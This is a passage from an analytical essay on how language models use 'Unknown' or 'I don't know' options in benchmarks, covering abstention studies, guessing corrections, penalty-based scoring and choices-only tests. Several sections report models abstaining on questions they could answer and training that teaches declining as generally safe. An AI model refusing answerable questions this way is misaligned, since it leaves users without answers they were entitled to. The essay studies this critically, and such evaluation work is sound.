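| MedQA (medical exams) | 94.2 → 92.6 (0.6) | 82.8 → 79.9 (2.5) | 97.1 → 94.3 (1.0) |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.2 → 88.8 (1.4) | 76.1 → 75.5 (2.4) | 90.1 → 90.1 (1.8) |
| LogiQA (logic, four options) | 73.4 → 69.2 (3.6) | 50.6 → 50.2 (5.6) | 69.7 → 68.1 (7.4) |

Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points on the true/false problems, where the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, but by only 1.2 points on the four-option questions. Ling and colleagues call the true/false result "abstention inflation" and argue that the mere presence of an extra option triggers it.

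Relabelling the answers to the true/false problems as A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points for any model and dataset. "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" worked about as well as "Unknown". When the third option was a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often as "Unknown", with differences of at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

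Moving the "unknown" option to first or second place changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed it by at most 7.4 points in the two models whose temperature the team could adjust. Models abstained more often on harder problems, but the rate could exceed 20% even on problems that need only one to three steps.

The abstentions were also stable. When the team asked the same questions three more times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of the problems where they had chosen it before. If each attempt were an independent draw at the model's overall abstention rate, that figure would be 8.2%. This rules out random noise as the main cause, but the models could still be uncertain, because a model that can't solve a problem on one attempt will probably fail on the next too.

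### How many answers did the models know?

Ling's team argue that the abstentions aren't genuine uncertainty because the models could often solve the problems. When a model had chosen "Unknown", they gave it the same problem again and told it to pick true or false. It was right 66.1% of the time.

Guessing at random between two options would get half of the problems right, so the models' 66.1% accuracy overstates how many answers they knew. The classical correction for guessing gives *k* = 2 × 0.661 − 1 = 0.32, which means the models knew the answer to about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest. Ling and colleagues make this calculation in an appendix. For individual models and datasets, the result ranges from 5% to 67%.

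They call the 32% a strict lower bound, but it could be too high. In the rerun, they removed the option but also continued the same conversation, told the model to pay more attention, and said that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This gave the model a second attempt, its earlier reasoning to build on, and the information that an answer existed, which may account for some of the correct answers.

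The original results give another estimate that doesn't depend on the rerun. Across the six combinations of model and logic dataset, adding "Unknown" lowered the share of correct answers by 19.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 14.7. If the models otherwise answered as before, they had previously got 57% of the problems they abstained on right. Using the guessing formula, we can estimate that they knew the answers to only 15% of those problems.

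The same formula also shows how often each model would abstain if it did so exactly when it would otherwise guess.

| Model and dataset | Estimated guesses without the option (%) | "Unknown" when offered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 43.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 47.0 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 26.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 31.6 | 22.2 |
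| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 24.0 | 15.4 |

In all six cases, the models abstained on fewer problems than they would otherwise have guessed on. Ling's team describe GPT-5.4-nano on FLD as the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, since it abstained on more problems (69.4%) than it had answered correctly (61.9%). But a model would score 61.9% on true/false problems by knowing 24% of the answers and guessing the other 76%. In the rerun, GPT-5.4-nano correctly answered 52.5% of the problems it had abstained on, which is no better than chance, so it seems to have been right to abstain.

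The 19.8-point fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the option did harm. Blind guesses between two options are right half the time on average, so abstaining instead of guessing on 34.5% of the problems would lower accuracy by about 17 points. Accuracy on the problems attempted rose from 79% to 91%.

This reasoning assumes the two-state model, in which a language model either knows the answer or guesses. But language models can also make definite mistakes in a long deduction. If every wrong answer came from such a mistake and the models never guessed, they would have known the answers to all the abstained problems they got right, which is 57% of the abstained problems in the original results and 66% in the rerun. Models may also lean vaguely towards the right answer without having solved the problem. This raises their score, so they would have known fewer answers than the two-state model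 implies. The experiment shows that the models abstained on some problems they could solve, but how many is very uncertain.

### Abstaining or giving a wrong answer?

Calling these replies abstentions has a more basic problem. Both logic datasets contain problems that the given facts don't settle, and the correct label for those is "Unknown" (or "Uncertain", in FOLIO). Ling's team left these problems out of the main experiment, but their prompt still allowed for them. They asked whether the conclusion was true or false when there was no extra option, but when there was one, they asked in the FLD prompt whether the conclusion was "logically true, false, or undetermined given the facts".

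So "Unknown" probably meant that the facts don't settle the matter. That was a wrong answer, which is different from declining to answer. A model that searches for a proof and finds none must still choose true or false if those are the only options, but with a third label for unprovable conclusions, it can naturally choose that instead.

The results with random words fit this reading. The instruction still mentioned "undetermined" when the options were "True", "False" and "Triangular", so the models could infer what "Triangular" stood for. The experiment shows that they will give a random word the one role left open by the prompt, but not that they would choose an extra option that had no role.

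Ling's team also asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" 94.6% to 100% of the time. The team sees this as a failure of introspection, in which models deny an ability that they have. A simpler explanation is that the models used "Unknown" in its literal sense, to mean that the answer is not known.

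In one of the printed examples, the premises say that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. Jack must therefore be human and, if "either … or" means not both, can't be a phone. The statement "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is false. GPT-5.4-nano answered "False" when it had two options, but "Uncertain" when that was offered as a third.

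The model answered "Uncertain", reasoning that the premises don't imply that Jack is an iPhone. Ling's team count this as reaching the right answer, "False", and then overriding it. But the premises also don't imply the conclusion when "Uncertain" is the right answer. To justify "False", the model needed to show that Jack can't be an iPhone, and it never did.

This seems to be common. The team used a separate language model to extract the conclusion from the written reasoning on every problem where the original model abstained. It found the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. The team acknowledge that they can't distinguish this split from an even one, so it is weak evidence that the reasoning usually contained the right answer.

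The models could tell the two kinds of problem apart to some extent. They chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on 600 undetermined problems, compared with 34.5% on the solvable ones.

The comparison with four-option questions doesn't isolate the cause either, because the subject matter changes along with the format. "Unknown" can be the correct answer to a logic problem but is an odd answer to a school science question. A fairer test would turn the science questions into true/false statements and add "Triangular" as a third option, without mentioning undetermined answers. If models still chose "Triangular" often, the extra option itself would be a convincing explanation.

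### What training and model size do

Training seems to affect how readily a model chooses "unknown". Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it follows requests. In the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention on the logic problems. On FLD, abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger sizes, accuracy still rose but abstention changed little.

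The team suggests that the training examples confuse two cases. A model may decline because a problem has no answer or because the problem is too hard for it. Both replies look equally acceptable to raters, so the model learns that declining is generally safe.

They found a similar pattern inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model with several published versions. They estimated how strongly each layer favoured the word "Unknown" over the two definite answers. Adding the option increased this preference sharply in the last layers of the instruction-tuned version, less in the version without instruction tuning, and hardly at all in one trained only by reinforcement learning. Some increase was to be expected because the new prompt included the word and instructions for when to choose it, so the differences between versions are more informative than the increase itself.

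*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Rath trained small models on text that included examples of refusals. Even when these made up only 1% of the text, the models chose an abstention option on most science questions, and in the worst case on 95% of them, although abstaining was never correct. Without the option, the same models answered as accurately as before the training. The option clearly produced the abstentions here, since the models had the knowledge and the questions had no third verdict to confuse them. But because the effect came from deliberate training, it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models.

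Rath's results also suggest caution about single runs. When untrained models answered BBQ's ambiguous questions twice, up to 27% of the "unknown" answers in one run became stereotyped answers in the other.

A further limitation is that the abstention rates for the three commercial models in Ling's study may not apply to the products people use under those names. A partner company ran the models on its own hardware and gave the team access, and the team say that this makes the models' performance "very different from that of publicly available versions".

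### Why did GPT-4o abstain so often?

GPT-4o's abstention rate of 36.67% on TempoMed-Bench is much higher than the four-option results in Ling's study, where no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. The medical subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the highest rate on MedQA, which also describes patients and offers four answers, was 2.5%.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain it either. GPT-5.4-nano scored 50.6% on LogiQA without the extra option, so by the guessing formula it knew about 34% of the answers and guessed the rest. Yet it chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of the questions, so the option reveals far too little uncertainty on questions like these.

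The kind of knowledge a question tests may matter more. A model can usually reason its way to some answer on a LogiQA question or a typical exam case, but TempoMed-Bench questions are about what one society recommended in one year. A model that hasn't memorized the document may treat the question as something to look up, even if it could work out a sensible answer from general medical knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a test could remove the society and year from questions whose answers have never changed.

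Models also differ in how readily they abstain, regardless of the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on Arctic science and found that abstention depended much more on the model than on whether the correct answer was listed. When it was listed, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%, and OpenAI's models alone covered that range. Replacing the correct answer with a distractor raised every model's rate, but the increase was statistically significant for only two of them.

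The same is true of TempoMed-Bench, and larger models don't consistently abstain less. Qwen2.5-14B chose "I do not know the answer" in 31.62% of its replies, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B chose it in 0.46%. This is the opposite of what Ling's team found for Gemma.

A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4o could have correctly answered many of the questions on which it abstained. When it chose a substantive answer, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1, which never abstained. If GPT-4o had attempted every question and also scored 78%, it would have been right on about 71% of the questions it declined. If it could only have guessed blindly on those, its overall accuracy would have been about 60%, close to that of Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model. Its actual accuracy would probably have fallen between 60% and 78%, so it likely could have done better than guessing on the questions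 it declined.

But GPT-4o doesn't choose such options indiscriminately. In the clinical cases of Guo and colleagues, it chose "None of the Above" only 30% of the time even though the correct diagnosis was missing, and it chose "I don't know" even less often. Whether it abstains also seems to depend on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 answerable four-option questions with its later decisions to abstain, allowing for each question's difficulty and subject, and concluded that confidence drives those decisions.

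These findings are compatible if a model abstains when its confidence falls below some threshold. Its confidence may reflect what it knows, while the threshold depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. Two models with the same knowledge could then abstain at very different rates, but each would still tend to decline the questions it is less likely to get right.

Asking GPT-4o the declined questions again without the option, in a new conversation, would largely answer this question. Accuracy near 25% would suggest that it didn't know the answers, while accuracy near 71% would mean that it knew many of them. *Second Guess* (2026) uses a related comparison to detect uncertainty. It asks each four-option question with and without an added "I don't know" option and treats any change of answer as a sign that the model is unsure, whether the model abstains or switches to another substantive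 answer.

### People who answer "don't know"

Survey researchers debated the same question about people long before it arose for language models. Interviewers who test political knowledge have often told respondents that it's fine to say "don't know". Jeffery Mondak objected to this in *Developing Valid Knowledge Scales* (2001). Some people say "don't know" despite partial knowledge, while others who know no more guess and are sometimes right. The score then reflects willingness to guess as well as knowledge, so he recommended discouraging "don't know" answers.

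Robert Luskin and John Bullock replied in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011). In their survey experiments, discouraging "don't know" answers produced more correct choices on multiple-choice questions, but they attributed most of the increase to lucky guesses. When people had to answer in their own words, which makes guessing much harder, there was still a gain in knowledge, but it was small. Ling's 66% has the same problem, since a forced answer can be right by luck.

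Dutch medical students take a progress test four times a year that covers what a new graduate should know. Beginners can't be expected to answer most of it, so the test lets them choose a question mark instead. To see what knowledge this option hides, researchers asked students to mark the answer they thought most likely even when they didn't know. According to *The progress test of medicine*, students got a lower percentage right when they could use the question mark. The researchers took this as a sign that making people answer brings out partial knowledge. Without a correction for guessing, though, random guesses alone would be expected to raise the percentage.

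The schools kept the question-mark option anyway because they wanted future doctors to learn to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That is a reason to offer the option in training, regardless of how it affects the measurement.

Students' scores also depend on personality. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* explains that cautious students tend to choose the question mark even when they have partial knowledge, because they lose points for wrong answers, while bolder students attempt more questions. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, also consider risk-taking a source of score differences unrelated to knowledge.

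Comparing tests with and without an "unknown" option fairly takes some effort with people, because they may remember a question they have seen before. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* used two separate sets of 100 questions, matched on difficulty, number of distractors, and how often earlier students had chosen "I don't know". The comparison is much easier with a language model, because one can ask exactly the same question with and without the option, each time in a new conversation.

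## How should an "unknown" answer be scored?

GPT-4o answered "I do not know the answer" in more than a third of its replies on TempoMed-Bench. Guan and colleagues calculate accuracy as a share of all replies, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. GPT-4o would have scored higher by guessing at random instead of abstaining, because about a quarter of those guesses would have been right.

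When a benchmark scores only accuracy, a model never gains by abstaining, however uncertain it is. A benchmark can change this by subtracting points for wrong answers, and the size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

### When does answering pay?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and abstaining scores 0. If the option a model favours has a chance *p* of being correct, answering earns on average

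*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table shows the threshold for four penalties and the average points per answer in three situations.

| Penalty *L* | Answer if *p* is above | Blind guess among four | Torn between two options | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | +0.33 | +0.87 |
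| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 | +0.60 |

If a model has ruled out both never-correct distractors but can't tell which of the two remaining recommendations is newer, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. It should answer if *L* is 1/3 and abstain if *L* is 3. If *L* is 1, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

For four-option questions, *L* = 1/3 gives the classical correction for guessing, under which a blind guess neither gains nor loses points on average. A model that can rule out one distractor has a one-in-three chance of being right and should answer. A benchmark meant to reward models for admitting doubt therefore needs a larger penalty.

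Giving partial credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. Adding *L* to each score and dividing by 1 + *L* changes them to 1, *L*/(1 + *L*) and 0. Losing 3 points for a wrong answer is therefore equivalent to earning three quarters of a point for "I don't know".

### Penalties in human exams

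Many large exams have used such rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States and, in earlier years, the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. Until 2016, the SAT applied the classical correction for five-option questions, taking off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. For machines, the idea goes back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow analysed how a recognition system should balance errors against refusals to decide.

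The usual objection, familiar from the Dutch progress test, is that scores then depend partly on willingness to take risks. Whether guessing raises the score depends on the size of the penalty. For example, two students might each be able to rule out exactly one wrong option on each of 20 four-option questions. One guesses among the remaining three options on every question, and the other leaves all 20 blank. Their knowledge is the same, but the student who guesses gains 2.2 points on average with *L* = 1/3 and loses 6.7 with *L* = 1.

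Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the bold student would then gain 6.7 points. But if a teacher tells everyone to answer every question and they all do, the difference disappears.

A language model shows the equivalent of boldness when it abstains only at low confidence, and this can likewise change its score even if its knowledge stays the same.

### TempoMed-Bench with penalties

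Guan and colleagues don't use penalties, but they publish the share of each kind of answer, so penalised scores can be calculated. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 44.95% of replies and chose a wrong one in 7.59% + 1.67% = 9.26%, so with *L* = 1 it scores 44.95 − 9.26 = 35.7 points per 100 replies. The table compares GPT-4o's score with those of two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Scoring rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o |
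|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 59.6 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Accuracy on attempts | 59.9 | 67.7 | 82.9 |
| *L* = 1/3 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| *L* = 1 | 19.7 | 24.3 | 35.7 |
| *L* = 3 | −60.1 | −19.9 | 17.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest Qwen model, ranks first on plain accuracy, and GPT-4o ranks last. The order reverses when the models are scored by accuracy on attempts or with *L* = 1. With *L* = 1/3, Qwen2.5-7B is still first, but GPT-4o is second. GPT-4o overtakes Qwen2.5-7B once *L* exceeds about 0.48, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 32%. So anyone who thinks a model should be at least one-third sure before it answers a medical question should prefer GPT-4o's answers.

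Some of these differences are unreliable. With 721 questions, GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Qwen2.5-7B at *L* = 1 is about 3.7 standard errors, assuming the two models' results are independent and each question is a single observation. The 4.5-point gap between the two Qwen models is less than one standard error. At *L* = 1/3, all three models are too close to rank with confidence.

How unreadable replies are scored also matters, since they make up 9.12% of GPT-4o's replies. In the table's penalised scores, they earn 0 points, like abstentions. If they counted as wrong answers, GPT-4o would score 26.6 at *L* = 1 and still come first, but at *L* = 1/3 it would fall to 38.8, level with Qwen2.5-14B.

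Measuring accuracy only on attempted questions doesn't require choosing a penalty, but it is easy to exploit. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 720 would score 100%. The score is only useful together with the share of questions attempted.

GPT-4o's high penalised scores also don't show that it abstained on the right questions. The more favourable of the two estimates in the discussion of its abstentions is that it could have answered about 71% of the declined questions correctly. In that case, answering them would have raised its score by about 15 points at *L* = 1 and lowered it by about 6 points at *L* = 3. If it could only have guessed blindly, answering them would have lowered its score by about 18 points even at *L* = 1.

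All these scores apply a rule that may not have been in the models' prompts. The test questions that Guan and colleagues print include no scoring rule or advice on when to choose the "unknown" option. GPT-4o may have answered as if errors were penalized, and GPT-4.1, which never abstained, as if they were not. The re-scored results therefore describe how the models answer without such instructions. The models might have ranked differently if the prompts had stated the penalty.

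### The case for stating the penalty

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that scoring rules are partly why language models state falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked every answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

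Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods. If they choose by accuracy, they will tend to favor data and methods that make a model guess rather than abstain. Special tests for false statements can't offset this as long as the best-known benchmarks reward guessing.

The paper proposes adding a sentence to each question that states the penalty and the threshold. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the formula above solved for *L*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

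It is also easier to agree on a scoring rule if the prompt states it. How much harm an error does depends on who is asking and why, so developers would dispute any hidden penalty. Even an arbitrary penalty is fair if it is in the prompt, because each model can adapt to it. One model could then be the best at every threshold, whereas a hidden penalty favours models that happen to be cautious to the right degree.

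The same four researchers tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, once without a scoring rule and once with the rule stated as a credit for abstaining. When *L* was 0, the rule told the models to always make their best guess. The table gives points per 100 questions.

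| Model | *L* = 0, rule not stated | *L* = 0, rule stated | *L* = 1, rule not stated | *L* = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

Knowing the rule never lowered a score, and at *L* = 1 it raised all four. It also changed the rankings. GPT-5 was 12 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 when neither knew the rule, but only 4 points more accurate when both had to guess.

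Without a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and declined about 33%. When it had to guess, it got another 9% of the questions right. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 27% of the questions it had declined, well below the 50% threshold for *L* = 1. Most of those abstentions were therefore sensible under that rule, although they all counted as failures under plain accuracy.

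Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce false statements, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 18 to 30. The other three models showed the same pattern. At *L* = 0, the researchers used a different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and this also seemed to help.

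They acknowledge that stated penalties have a drawback, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A model might follow a threshold perfectly in a test and still guess too much in ordinary conversation. A test with a hidden penalty is closer to normal use, and it could measure whether the model recognises by itself that an error about a drug dose is worse than one about a film. But the testers would then have to decide how bad each error is. The three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining also have no place for a hedged answer such as "probably Burnham, but I'm not certain".

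### Do models act on a stated penalty?

The four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the two-answer method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response. In their test, RiskEval, they told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 0, and varied the stated loss for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. They also asked for a confidence figure with each answer. With a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which most of their answers were wrong.

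As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same. This is correct, since a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is true. But their decisions to answer or abstain should have changed. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decision agreed with its stated confidence on only 26% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, replacing an answer with an abstention whenever the stated confidence fell below it. This raised the scores of all ten models. On a scale that divides the points by 1 + *L*, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 at the high penalties. The team concludes that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

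The scores on Humanity's Last Exam only weakly support that conclusion. None of the ten models scored above zero at the high penalties, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them all. Much of the gain may have come simply from answering fewer questions. The models were also badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence, for example, was 89%, about 50 points above its accuracy.

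The prompt may explain some of the models' rigidity, because it asked them to "provide your best answer", which conflicts with an invitation to abstain. A second version that told them to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference, but it still asked for a best answer.

It isn't clear why RiskEval found so little response when Kalai's team found some. Kalai's team tested leading models on short factual questions, while RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper models and included problems that require long reasoning. Describing the rule as a penalty rather than a credit is probably not the reason, since Kalai's team got similar results with both wordings in a small check. Running the same models on the same questions with both prompts would help explain the difference.

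### A penalty when no option is correct

Kim and Jung tested a different kind of decision in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always best. The stated rule gave 4 points for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong choice. They also compared three instructions. One gave only the scoring rule and told the model to maximise its expected score, another told it to abstain if unsure, and the third to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

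The table shows how often four of the models still chose a wrong option. It includes only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times when the correct option was present, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the wrong choices.

| Model | Told no option may be correct, penalty 0.5 | Same, penalty 1 | Same, penalty 2 | Scoring rule only, penalty 1 | Told to abstain if unsure, penalty 1 |
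|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 27.6% | 26.6% | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% | 32.5% |

Kim and Jung found that quadrupling the penalty changed the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of the six models they compared this way. Telling the models that there might be no correct option helped far more. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, it cut the rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

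This isn't good evidence that models ignore penalties, though. Because a correct answer was worth 4 points, the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. Changing the penalty would matter only if a model were between 11% and 33% sure of an option. Kim and Jung also varied the penalty only under the third instruction, whose rule for abstaining doesn't depend on the penalty.

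The printed replies suggest that the models answered as if the options had to include the correct one. In one reply, GPT-5-mini correctly calculates the sum of a series as about 1.582, doesn't find it among the options, and picks 1.618 as the closest. In another, it works out that the answer is 3 but then concludes that the intended answer must be 6, the solution to a related problem. Such a choice can make sense under the stated rule if the model treats the question as misprinted, because at a penalty of 1 it needs only a 20% chance of matching the answer key to break even.

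The examples also show why the instruction "abstain if unsure" helped so little. The model was confident in the right answer, but that answer wasn't among the options. Such an instruction would fit TempoMed-Bench better, because its options always include the correct answer.

### Benchmarks that subtract points

Some current evaluations do penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the same penalty for a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer in their own words without search tools. The main score is

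100 × (correct − wrong)/(all questions)

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as 0, so the score runs from −100 to 100.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although its accuracy of 36% was below the 39% of GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 49% of all questions, which puts its score near −10. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but it declined to answer far more often, and the same calculation puts its score at about −6, above GPT-5's.

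A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it rare in practice, because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. The weakness also arises partly because they selected questions that leading models found difficult. On an easier set, more models would have scored above zero without answering any differently.

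The prompt told the models to answer only if they were confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong, but it didn't give the penalty for a wrong answer. With *L* = 1, a model that assigns its answer a 60% chance of being correct should answer, but it might reasonably abstain based on the prompt. The benchmark therefore also measures how a model interprets "confident".

Scores have since risen. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy in spring 2026, the highest up to then, and gave wrong answers to nearly nine out of ten of the questions it didn't get right. That share was higher than GPT-5's, but it applied to fewer questions. About 38% of all its answers would have been wrong, giving a score of roughly 19, well above the leader at launch. A penalty of 1 can therefore still reward a model that rarely admits ignorance, if it knows enough. With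 *L* = 3, the same answers would score about −57.

### Should an outdated answer cost more?

Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers usually penalise them all equally, but a benchmark with labelled distractors could penalise some more than others. An outdated answer can be especially misleading because a user who looks it up may find a real guideline that supports it. However, it was once accepted practice, whereas a distractor that was never correct may be reckless, like the radiotherapy checklist without human checks.

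Which error does more harm depends on the question. An outdated answer could be the most harmful one on the list if a medical society withdrew the treatment because it killed patients, but the least harmful error if the society only came to prefer a slightly better treatment. A fixed extra penalty for outdated answers would be wrong in the second case.

The weights can also change which model ranks higher. With a penalty of 1 for every wrong answer on TempoMed-Bench, Gemma-3-4B scores 16.7 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 15.6. If the penalty is 2 for outdated answers and 1 for answers that were never correct, Gemma stays ahead, at −6.0 against −9.7. If those penalties are swapped, Llama leads with 1.6 against −2.1. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

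An extra penalty for outdated answers would also be hard to state in the prompt. If outdated answers lose 3 points and other errors lose 1, a model deciding between the old and current versions of a guideline should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, rather than 50%. But it can follow that rule only if the prompt explains it, and the explanation would reveal that one of the options used to be correct, which could help the model find the current answer.

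For a general benchmark, it is safer to penalize both kinds of error equally and report the share of each, as Guan and colleagues do. A hospital choosing a model can then apply its own weights, ideally after doctors have judged how harmful each wrong option would be. A higher penalty for outdated answers would also affect models whose training ended before the guideline changed. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how safe a model is to use today, but not if it is meant to measure how well the model learned from its training data.

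## Can a model pick the current answer without knowing it?

A penalty for errors discourages blind guessing, but it has no effect on a model that can identify the correct option from the way the question is written. The option may stand out by its wording, position or length. Providing options also makes a question easier in general, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

### Answering without the question

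To look for giveaways, researchers use a choices-only test, in which the model must pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the stem. Poliak and colleagues used the idea in 2018 for a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger applied it to large language models in 2024 in *Artifacts or Abduction*, whose title refers to two ways of beating chance. Artifacts are accidental giveaways, such as a correct answer that is always more carefully worded. Abduction means working out what the question probably was. Given only the names Starmer, Burnham, Streeting and Miliband, a model may infer that the question is about the prime minister and answer it from knowledge.

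In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using six well-known benchmarks. They left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question. Most models scored far above chance without the questions. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B got more than half the answers right on four of the six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the text and 89.2% with it. Scores were close to chance only in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options all look alike.

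To find the cause, the team shuffled the options, which hardly changed the scores. On the harder ARC science questions, for example, the average went from 38.4% to 38.2%. Replacing the three distractors with wrong answers from other questions in the same subject had a larger effect, lowering Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. The correct answers had not changed, so the model must have relied partly on the combination of options.

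Cao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on the test questions and had memorized which option was correct in each set. To support this, they trained LLaMA-3-8B on the questions from 15 subjects of a Chinese benchmark. Its choices-only score rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others.

This shows that memorising questions can produce high choices-only scores, but not that it did so in the 17 models. Exchanging the distractors also removes other cues. For instance, people often write distractors as variations on the correct answer, so the correct answer may be the one that has most in common with the rest. When the team repeated the training experiment with LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, the score on the untouched subjects rose too, from 27.7% to 36.5%, so that model may have learned something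 about what correct answers look like in general.

Cao and colleagues recommend removing questions that models can answer without the stem. They drop a question if a model picks the correct option in at least two of four shuffled versions. A model guessing at random among four options would do that 26% of the time, so the rule also removes many sound questions. Scores on the shortened benchmarks fell, by an average of 22.8 points on HellaSwag, but some of that drop occurred because the rule removes questions that models tend to get right.

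On TempoMed-Bench, a model might find the current answer through giveaways in the options or by inferring the question from them. Contamination is not a concern for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which all came out before the benchmark. Guan and colleagues don't report a choices-only test, which would be unusually informative here because the year is in the stem. Without the stem, neither the current nor the outdated answer is right. If a model still picked the current answer 60% of the time and the outdated one 20%, its preference would come from the options or from a general tendency to choose newer medicine. A score of 70% on the normal questions would then be much weaker evidence that the model knew the current answers.

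### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

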